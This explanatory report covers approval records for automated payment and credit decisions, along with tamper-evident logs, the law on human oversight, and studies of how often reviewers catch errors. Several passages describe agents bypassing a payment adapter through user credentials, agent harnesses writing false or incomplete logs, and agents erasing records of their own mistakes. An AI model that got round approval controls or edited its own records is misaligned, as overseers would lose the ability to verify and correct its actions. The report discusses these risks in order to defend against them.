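1. When the process starts, a program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy and notes how far the *approval ledger* has got. This ledger is a list of decisions that accepts new entries but no changes, and it has nothing to do with the accounts.
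2. The reviewer sees an *evidence snapshot*, a fixed copy of the evidence that the policy requires. The system stores it with its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does.
3. The system adds the decision to the approval ledger, with the reviewer's identity and credentials.
4. A separate program, the *commit adapter*, checks the decision against four conditions and makes the payment only if all of them hold.

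| Condition | What the adapter checks | A payment it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The steps the item actually went through include the approval required on that route | One that bypassed review through a backup screen |
| Fixed policy | The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | One approved before the firm lowered its limits |
| Same content | The payment's hash matches the hash in the approval | One whose bank account changed after approval |
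| Valid reuse or automation | An earlier decision covered equivalent evidence under the same policy and its reviewer still qualifies, or an automatic rule passed its own checks | One that relies on an approver who has since left |

An edit needs three hashes, one each for the old version, the change and the new version. The system applies the recorded change to the old version and checks that the result matches the new one. On the chair invoice, the recorded change affects only the total. If someone had also changed the account number in version 2, the result would not match and the system would refuse to record the approval. This check protects only the data that the hashes cover, so a hash of the supplier's PDF alone would not reveal a different account in the payment instruction.

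Only the adapter holds the payment credential. A firm can do this with a short-lived credential for each payment, or with network rules that let nothing else reach the bank. An attacker who controls the agent could then delay payments but could not forge an approval or bypass the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that coding agents usually run commands with access to the user's credentials, so those agents could bypass the adapter. These protections also fail if an attacker takes over the adapter, the transaction manager, the program that validates the required steps, or the approval ledger.

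If the bank's system fails after the approval is recorded on the ledger, the adapter retries with a key derived from the approval's hash. The key prevents a duplicate payment only if the bank recognises it.

If a payment meets the four conditions, someone with authority approved it under the current policy, but the payment can still be wrong. Citibank's $900 million transfer would probably have met all four, because the bank sent exactly what its three approvers had approved.

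### The test on 271,035 traces

Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from three public datasets: 33,056 reviews of agents' code changes, 236,532 machine translations that people edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 decisions on writing suggestions. The stored content matched its recorded hash in all 252,386 cases where content existed. This confirms that the records can be rebuilt intact, but does not test whether the design would stop an unauthorised action. A separate check on 999 invented workflow plans made no errors in telling sound plans from those whose approval was missing, incomplete or of the wrong kind.

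They also tested what would happen if the system reused an earlier decision whenever the evidence matched. This would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews, 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72% of the decisions on suggestions. But the reused decision differed from the person's actual one in about 32% of the skipped translation reviews and 38% of the skipped decisions on suggestions. Reusing decisions in finance calls for further caution because an invoice that exactly matches one already approved may be a duplicate.

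An automatic rule for low-risk translations eliminated another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of its decisions differed from the decisions people had made. The approval ledger recorded which rule had made each decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to that rule. A finance team that loosens a threshold would want to be able to trace changes in its decisions the same way.

None of the data came from finance, and nobody has compared the design with an approval system in use. The public data also lacked reviewers' credentials, so the researchers tested the credential check on made-up credentials. The design allows one decision source at each gate, so a payment that needs a maker, a checker and a manager would require several gates or an extension. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open how such an extension should ensure that the approvers are independent.

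### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

A database can be made append-only by giving programs permission to insert entries but not to change or delete them, as *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) recommends. But an administrator can usually restore the missing permissions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that anyone relying on an append-only log still has to trust the organisation that runs it.

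A *hash chain* makes changes visible. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash, its own sequence number and its own content:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

If someone alters entry 400, its content no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 401, so they must then recompute every later hash too. Someone who controls the whole database can do this, and the new chain will look valid. The firm can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor.

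Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes how a dishonest log keeper can also drop the newest entries and continue from an earlier point, or give different auditors different versions of the log. Auditors discover either only if they compare the hashes they received, so a chain that nobody audits offers no protection.

Checking a long chain is also slow. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole log. Proving that one entry is present then takes only a few hashes from each level. For a log of 80 million entries, this reduces the proof from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

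A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

| Protection | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Ordinary users and programs did not change old entries | That an administrator did not |
| Hash chain with an outside copy of the latest hash | Nobody has changed the entries since that copy | That they were true when written, or that none was left out |
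| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this entry | That the right person was using the key, or understood what she signed |

### Comparing the log with someone else's

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the program that runs an agent writes a false log. In 14 runs the program left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The program's own hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

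Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. One widely used program for running coding agents left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs, because it didn't record the replies it rejected or the fact that it had rejected them. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Careful reading often misses altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best separated them from the originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing a log with a second one kept outside the agent's program worked far better. In a test on new runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. All the tasks involved code, but the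 comparison should carry over to other work.

The bank's statement is an outside record of payments, and a firm should compare it with the decision records in both directions. A payment with no decision record may have bypassed the queue, and an approved payment that never appears on the statement may be stuck. The statement cannot confirm edits or rejections, so those need another independent source, such as the sign-in log of the firm's identity system.

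Zhao shows how much evidence a general claim needs. If the approval log is complete, one March payment of $18,600 without a manager's approval disproves the claim that a manager approved every payment over $10,000 that month. Supporting the claim requires a complete list of March payments from a source the payment team does not control, and a valid approval for each payment over $10,000.

### Signatures that have to last

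If the algorithm used to sign approvals becomes breakable, a forger can produce a backdated approval with a signature that passes every check. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes how to protect signed documents that an archive may keep for 30 years or more. Before the old algorithm fails, the archive obtains a new timestamp from an outside authority that uses a stronger algorithm. The timestamp proves that the signature existed while forging it was still impractical.

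If only the signature algorithm behind the timestamps is weakening, the archive can timestamp the old timestamps without retrieving the documents. If the hash algorithm that covers the documents is weakening, the archive has to retrieve and hash every document again. A firm should therefore record which algorithms protect each record and keep the original files accessible.

This has become more urgent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, so a firm cannot tell from the announcement whether its archive is at risk. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security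 systems to move to the newer standards faster and to make their algorithms easy to replace, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Making algorithms easy to replace also suits a payment archive, because its records may outlast several of them.

### Shared accounts, backdated approvals and missing evidence

If two reviewers share a login at month-end, an edit and its approval carry the same name, and nobody can show that different people made them. In Zhao's case, the mail system shows four emails from an account and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Separate logins for each person and agent would have shown whether a person or the agent sent it.

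A backdated approval makes a late decision look timely. Suppose a payment leaves on Friday, and a manager approves it on Monday but dates the approval Thursday. She cannot do this if the server sets the time. An administrator might still change the server's clock, but if the firm gave its auditor the latest hash on Friday evening, an entry added on Monday and dated Thursday will not fit the chain that the hash covers. If a manager has a good reason to review a payment late, the record should show Monday's date and describe her decision as a review after payment.

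In another part of Zhao's case, a storage move destroyed an hour of the authorisation server's log, including any record of a grant for one email. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", because a grant may have existed even though no record of it survives. The lost log should be reported as a separate failure. A reviewer asked to fill such a gap from memory should create a new entry with the date of writing and label it as a recollection.

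An agent that can edit its own log can erase records of its mistakes, either through a fault or because an attacker has taken control of it. The agent's account should not have permission to change log entries, and the programs that issue approvals and send payments should write their own entries.

### The privacy cost of timing reviewers

The times in a decision record show how long each review took, which managers need to plan staffing. They also give a minute-by-minute account of each reviewer's working day. They are easy to misread, because a 50-minute review may include a long call to a supplier, and a 20-second review may be careless or concern a very simple item. Reviewers who know their manager ranks them by speed have a reason to skip such calls.

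Solozobov replaces reviewers' names with codes by default. In a team of two, everyone can work out who each code refers to, so access rules matter more than codes. Managers can plan with team averages, and the firm can reserve individual reviewers' times for audits and investigations that have a stated reason.

Solozobov also suggests storing hashes in place of personal details. Short numbers should be hashed with a secret key. A nine-digit tax number has only a billion possible values, so without a key a computer can hash them all until one matches.

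Deleting personal data would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing the chain from hashes of that content and the decisions. The firm can later erase the encrypted content and still use the chain to prove that someone made each decision and what the outcome was. But investigators can no longer read the erased content, so the firm should erase evidence only when it no longer expects to have to defend the decision.

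## Who is answerable, and what supervisors, auditors and the law require

A complete decision record identifies who approved a payment, but whether the law requires the record, or the approval itself, depends on the kind of decision under review. Loan applications from individuals are subject to rules on human review, explanation and record retention, especially in Europe. Supplier invoices come mainly under accounting and tax rules, which leave most of the design of the review process to the firm. Some of the most detailed documents, including two that US bank supervisors issued in 2026, are not legally binding.

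### Human review at US banks

No general federal rule requires a person to review an automated payment or credit decision. The closest thing is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Its name comes from an order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The OCC uses the new term for the same technologies, so it covers software that reads invoices.

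The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, and that this harm matters more than the software's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists other factors that could determine how closely people are involved, such as whether an action is reversible and how many items the system handles. An entry posted to the wrong ledger account is easy to correct later, but an instant payment may be impossible to recover, so there is a stronger case for requiring advance approval of the payment. The framework also includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, which the OCC offers as an illustration.

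None of this is enforceable. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But banks still have a legal duty to operate safely and soundly, and a bank that lost control of its payment agents could breach it. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have already questioned banks about whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

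The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued in April with two other bank supervisors, covers only part of a typical exception queue. It applies to models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. If a rule stops changed bank accounts, a statistical score ranks fraud alerts, and a language-model agent investigates them, the guidance covers only the score. The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for not following it.

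The April guidance replaced a 2011 document that had shaped how banks test their models. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the supervisors removed it without a replacement. The November framework partly fills that gap, but only for examiners of OCC-supervised banks.

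Firms may not keep having a person approve every item in advance. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that firms at Bank of England roundtables in February 2026 said AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and asked for more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. That approach suits card payments, which nobody could approve one by one, but it is less suitable for loan refusals, because an applicant with an unusual history may need someone to look at their case.

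### Human oversight of credit in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, which include evaluating an individual's creditworthiness or setting a credit score. The category excludes loans to companies and systems that detect financial fraud. Ordinary invoice processing, payment repair and reconciliation are not on the high-risk list either. A fixed rule may not count as AI under the Act, because the definition still requires a system to infer how to produce its output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

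A credit-scoring system that can also detect fraud is still high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the fraud function avoids that classification only if it is a separate system with its own purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and as Addleshaw Goddard notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

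For a high-risk system, the provider must design the software so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence contradicts it. The lender must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The Act does not require a person to approve every refusal, so human-on-the-loop monitoring could be enough for some systems.

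Lenders now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules on credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. A system already on the market by the new date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Under a milder duty in the amended Act, any organisation that uses AI at work, including in its invoice team, must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it.

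Two other EU laws may affect queues sooner. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026, through national laws. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision. From July 2027, new anti-money-laundering rules will require meaningful human intervention when software decides whether to accept or drop a customer, but not for every alert that an analyst or program closes.

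### When a human step is real

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan or closing a bank account can have such effects. A firm may make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A company whose invoice is rejected has no such rights, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

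In December 2023, the Court of Justice limited lenders' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "Refuse" after the software has proposed it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

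Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could get an explanation from neither firm, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank would be unable to explain the score. The same could happen when a vendor's software makes the proposals in an exception queue and the lender's reviewers nearly always accept them.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A low override rate is ambiguous, because if reviewers change only one refusal in 200, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. A lender has a better case if it can show that its reviewers look at information the score left out, have time to weigh it and can grant a loan when the software proposes refusal. Similarly, under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should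 consider all the relevant data.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed firms to fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer's token click does not exempt it from these requirements, as is also the case in the EU.

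A British lender could therefore automate its refusals and send only the disputed ones to reviewers. Applicants who were wrongly refused a loan but did not complain would never enter the exception queue, so the lender would need to audit refusals at random to find them.

### Explaining a refusal

US law gives no general right to a human reviewer, but it requires lenders to give reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The rule covers consumer and business lending, with lighter requirements when the applicant is a larger business.

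RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular that applies this duty no matter how complex the model is. The circular interprets Regulation B, so withdrawing it would not remove the duty.

Human review makes it harder to generate an accurate explanation of a decision automatically. Suppose software proposes to refuse a loan because the applicant has too much debt. The reviewer finds that half the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, but refuses the loan anyway because she cannot verify the applicant's income. A letter based on the software's proposal would give the wrong reason, and the applicant might spend a year paying down debt when the lender only needed a payslip. The letter must draw on the reviewer's reason code, and the code must be specific enough to explain the refusal.

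EU law can require more detail about the method. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, which will matter to borrowers once the credit-scoring rules apply.

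Suppliers have no comparable general right to learn why software flagged an invoice, so they depend on their contracts and on the buyer's wish to keep them as suppliers.

### Audit evidence for listed companies

US securities law applies to the invoice queues of listed companies. These companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and must have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must do so too. A company that relies on an exception queue as a control must be able to show that the queue works, although the law does not require such a queue or specify what a decision record must contain.

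US audit standards direct the auditor to test whether a control operates as designed and whether the person who performs it has the necessary authority and competence. A signature alone proves little, so the auditor will want to know what the reviewer compared, how large a difference she would have investigated and what she did about any she found. If the auditor selects reviews from the software's list of exceptions, someone must also test that the list is complete, because an invoice that bypassed the queue will not be on it.

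A clean audit is still weak evidence of a high catch rate. Auditors commonly test about 25 examples of a control that staff perform many times a day. In the invented operation, reviewers miss 28 errors among 1,500 items each month. A random sample of 25 reviews has about a 62% chance of including none of these errors. Even if the sample includes one, the reviewer may have followed every step and been misled by a wrong warehouse receipt.

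Auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to investors. The operation's undetected errors cost about $420,000 a year. A company with billions in revenue might reasonably treat that as immaterial to its accounts, but its finance director may still want to recover the money.

### How long to keep the records

Retention periods differ by use and start on different dates. US lenders must keep records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, and records of most business applications for 12 months. Banks must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. Since March 2025, firms have had to keep records of transactions subject to US sanctions rules for ten years. An unlisted company with none of these duties generally needs to keep its invoices for at least three years after filing the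 tax return they support.

The rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, come closest to the tamper-evident storage that researchers propose. Firms must keep most required records for three or six years, depending on the type. An electronic system must either prevent anyone from changing or erasing a record, or log every change and deletion, with the time and who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original. The rules cover only listed types of record, so a firm has to work out which of its agents' outputs are covered.

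Analysts close most money-laundering alerts without filing a suspicious activity report, and this is the outcome for which the rules require the least evidence. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors confirmed that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file. A bank that doesn't document these decisions will save time, but it will have little evidence to check whether its analysts close alerts correctly. A short reason code for each closed alert is a reasonable compromise.

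The AI Act will require lenders to keep a credit-scoring system's automatic logs for at least six months, and banks to store them with the documents that financial law already requires. Six months is short for a loan dispute, but the GDPR forbids firms to keep personal data longer than they need it. A sensible policy therefore sets a retention period for each part of the record. Firms can delete minute-by-minute data about reviewers long before the evidence for a payment, but they should suspend deletion altogether while an investigation or lawsuit is open.

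### Who the law names

The law mostly assigns responsibility to firms and their senior managers. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company must personally certify its financial reports and confirm that they are responsible for its controls. In Britain, the Senior Managers Regime requires banks and many other financial firms to document which executive is responsible for each main area. Regulators can penalise that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2023, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not done enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready for its 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts.

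Under the OCC's softer framework, a bank's board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster. A footnote to the framework shows why it is useful to name someone. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and says the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but doesn't identify that person. James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the accompanying bulletin, according to Newsroom America.

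### Does naming the reviewer put the blame in the wrong place?

In an exception queue, the reviewer is the person most closely linked to any mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its builders, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

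The objection applies well to finance. Each reviewer in the invented operation decides 750 items a month and misses 14 errors, or 168 a year, while performing exactly as the plan assumes. After any large loss, the firm could find the reviewer's name on the approval and discipline her for a miss that its plan had allowed for, and a detailed decision record would make this easier.

The record would also leave out most of the problem, because most of the cost of undetected errors comes from invoices that no reviewer saw. Somebody chose the threshold that let those invoices through, but that person's name is not on them.

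Defenders of detailed records can reply that firms should record more decisions. The same system can store who set each threshold, who approved the number of reviewers, what error rate they expected and who could have stopped the process. An investigator can then compare the firm's instructions with its staffing. Suppose the written policy requires a full check of each item, which takes 15 minutes. Checking 1,500 items would take 375 hours, but the operation has only 252 hours of reviewer time. The manager who approved both figures made the policy impossible to follow before the reviewer started work.

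This reply is sound, but a firm can still use a record unfairly. Managers decide what the system stores and who investigates, and they may prefer retraining a clerk to revisiting their own budget. Outside pressure helps, as in the U.S. Bank case, where the Treasury fined the executive who had received warnings about understaffing. It could do so because staff had put the warnings in writing. A reviewer therefore needs a way to record that she lacks the time or evidence to decide, and her manager should not be able to delete the entry.

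US federal law has a useful test for individual blame. Officials who certify payments of public money must personally repay any that prove improper. The Government Accountability Office can relieve an official of this liability if they relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable diligence. By that standard, a reviewer who approved payment for 100 boxes of paper because warehouse records wrongly showed that 100 had arrived would not be at fault. A reviewer would be at fault if she had time to phone a supplier about a changed bank account but logged a call she never made.

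The table sets out the main duties. "Binds" refers to legal force on the firms in scope.

| Duty | Source | Scope | Binds? | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review in proportion to possible harm | OCC framework, November 2026 | AI at banks the OCC supervises | No | None required |
| Sound management of models | US supervisors' guidance, April 2026 | Statistical models at banks, mainly those over $30 billion | No | None required |
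| Human oversight and automatic logs | EU AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals, from December 2, 2027 | Yes | Logs for at least six months |
| Human review and explanation on request | EU Consumer Credit Directive | Automated assessment of consumers for credit | Yes, through national law | Depends on national law |
| Limits on solely automated decisions | GDPR Article 22; UK Act of 2025 | Serious decisions about individuals | Yes | No longer than necessary |
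| Specific reasons for refusal | US Regulation B | Consumer and business credit | Yes | 25 months for consumers, 12 for most businesses |
| Accurate books and authorised transactions | US securities law | Listed companies, including their invoices and reconciliations | Yes | No single period for companies; auditors keep their papers seven years |
| Prescribed business records | US broker-dealer rules | Securities firms | Yes | Three or six years for most records |
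| Suspicious activity reports and their evidence | US money-laundering rules | Banks | Yes | Five years after filing |
| Transaction records | US sanctions rules | Transactions subject to the rules | Yes | Ten years |
| Evidence for tax returns | US tax law | Businesses, including their supplier invoices | Yes | Usually three years after filing |
| A named executive for each main area | UK Senior Managers Regime | Banks and many other financial firms | Yes | None for individual queue decisions |

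## What studies show about errors and workload

The law may require a firm to have people review certain decisions, but it does not set the share of errors those reviewers must catch. Lonkar proposes counting four outcomes to measure how much a review achieves.

| Outcome | Example | Items a month in the invented operation |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | The reviewer corrects a misread total | 112 |
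| Error accepted | She approves a duplicate invoice | 28 |
| Correct item wrongly changed | She moves a water bill from the right ledger account to the wrong one | About 14 |
| Doubt escalated | She sends a foreign tax question to a specialist | Counted under the final decision |

In most reviews, none of these outcomes occurs because the reviewer confirms a correct proposal. Escalations need a separate count, since a reviewer could avoid accepting any errors by escalating every case without deciding it.

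The software in the invented operation makes 200 errors a month. After review, about 102 remain: 60 in invoices that nobody reviewed, 28 that reviewers missed and 14 that reviewers introduced. The table shows how this total depends on the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Never reviewed | Missed | Introduced | Errors remaining | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 14 | 74 | $32,180 |
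| 80% | 60 | 28 | 14 | 102 | $43,380 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 14 | 144 | $60,180 |
| No review | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | $80,000 |

If a firm assumes a catch rate of 80% and the real rate is 50%, it underestimates its losses by $16,800 a month. There is little published evidence on real catch rates in finance, and most studies measure something else, such as speed.

### Accountants who use AI

In 2025, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT released a study of accountants who use generative AI for bookkeeping. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The transaction data came from a company that sells AI accounting software.

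The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the main results. Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week than those who did not. Extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. AI users also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner; the average close took about three weeks.

Firms that used AI also spread their transactions over 12% more ledger accounts. Choi and Xie count this as better reporting, because finer categories carry more information. It doesn't show that the entries were right, though, since a repair bill can still be posted to the wrong account when there are more accounts to choose from.

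These comparisons are between firms that chose to use AI and firms that did not, and a well-run firm may both close its books quickly and buy new software early. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their registration of the study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and describe a planned experiment that randomly assigns accountants to work with or without AI. In a pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. That is encouraging, but a firm can't use a pilot on set tasks to predict how many errors its own reviewers will miss in an ordinary month.

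The software showed accountants a confidence score for each category. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped, while junior staff often accepted suggestions even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. This is the most important finding for an exception queue. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of the software's suggestions. A queue that sends its least certain items to its least experienced reviewers could therefore have both a low catch rate and a high wrong-change rate.

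Senior accountants also used AI more than their juniors for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which record costs or income in the period they belong to, before any money moves. A wrong accrual is harder to spot because there may be no invoice to compare it with.

### Fraud analysts and finance managers

Most published figures on fraud and money-laundering reviewers come from companies describing their own systems. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. A language model writes a short explanation of why each customer looks suspicious. When three full-time analysts used the software for a month, the share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302.

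This company case study had no control group and covered only one month. If "worthwhile" means that the analyst agreed with the alert, the written accounts could also explain part of the rise, since a persuasive account may lead an analyst to accept a weak alert. The analysts said the accounts reduced their mental effort, but the study does not report how many mules they missed.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) is a similar company evaluation of software that drafts suspicious activity reports. Six investigators at a financial technology firm rated the drafts 70% complete and estimated the time saved at 61%. The time estimate does not come from comparing finished reports prepared with and without the software.

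A randomised experiment gives better evidence about errors. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment with 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. The finance managers reviewed budget documents and the human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, all with planted errors. Every manager in a field saw the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

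Calling the software an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no significant difference on average. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, raised requests for further review by 22 points, and led managers to assign less of the responsibility to themselves. Because these differences appeared in one subgroup and not in the full sample, they may be a fluke and need repeating, though a firm could still call its invoice software a tool at no expense.

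The low catch rate is more worrying than the effect of the label. Wiles and colleagues describe the 7-point fall as a drop of roughly 16%, which implies that managers in this group caught only about 44% of the errors even when they thought a tool had made the documents. These managers were experienced and reviewed such work as part of their jobs, but they had no purchase order or receipt to compare with the draft, and no money was at risk.

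### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without investigators

A government benefits system provides a much larger set of decisions, some made with human involvement and some without. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify and penalise claimants who had supposedly committed fraud. The system decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

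| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators may not have caused the halving of the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the referred cases may have differed from the start. The review also included only people whom the agency had penalised, so the figures presumably leave out any claimant an investigator cleared.

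The same two percentages therefore fit very different catch rates. If the referred cases began with an 85% error rate, investigators must have cleared about 86% of the wrongly accused to bring it down to 44%, assuming they cleared nobody who was guilty. If the rate was already 44%, investigators may have caught no errors.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made many wrong fraud findings even in cases where staff were involved. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the agency, covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and explains why the agency reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter, which made it look as though they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

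Even a careful investigator who accepted that method would have confirmed the computer's finding. Similarly, Citibank's three approvers all shared one mistaken belief. All the other reasons combined led to reversals in about 13% of the cases reviewed. Some of those reversals relied on information that arrived only after the original decision.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most reversals, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work. News reports and officials often quote a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency's director, Dale (2023), still used that figure in an official letter. The final review supports a rate of 85% for the computer's own decisions, or 70% for both groups together.

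### Why reviewers accept wrong proposals

The best experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can show a doctor a wrong suggestion and know the right answer. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

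Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

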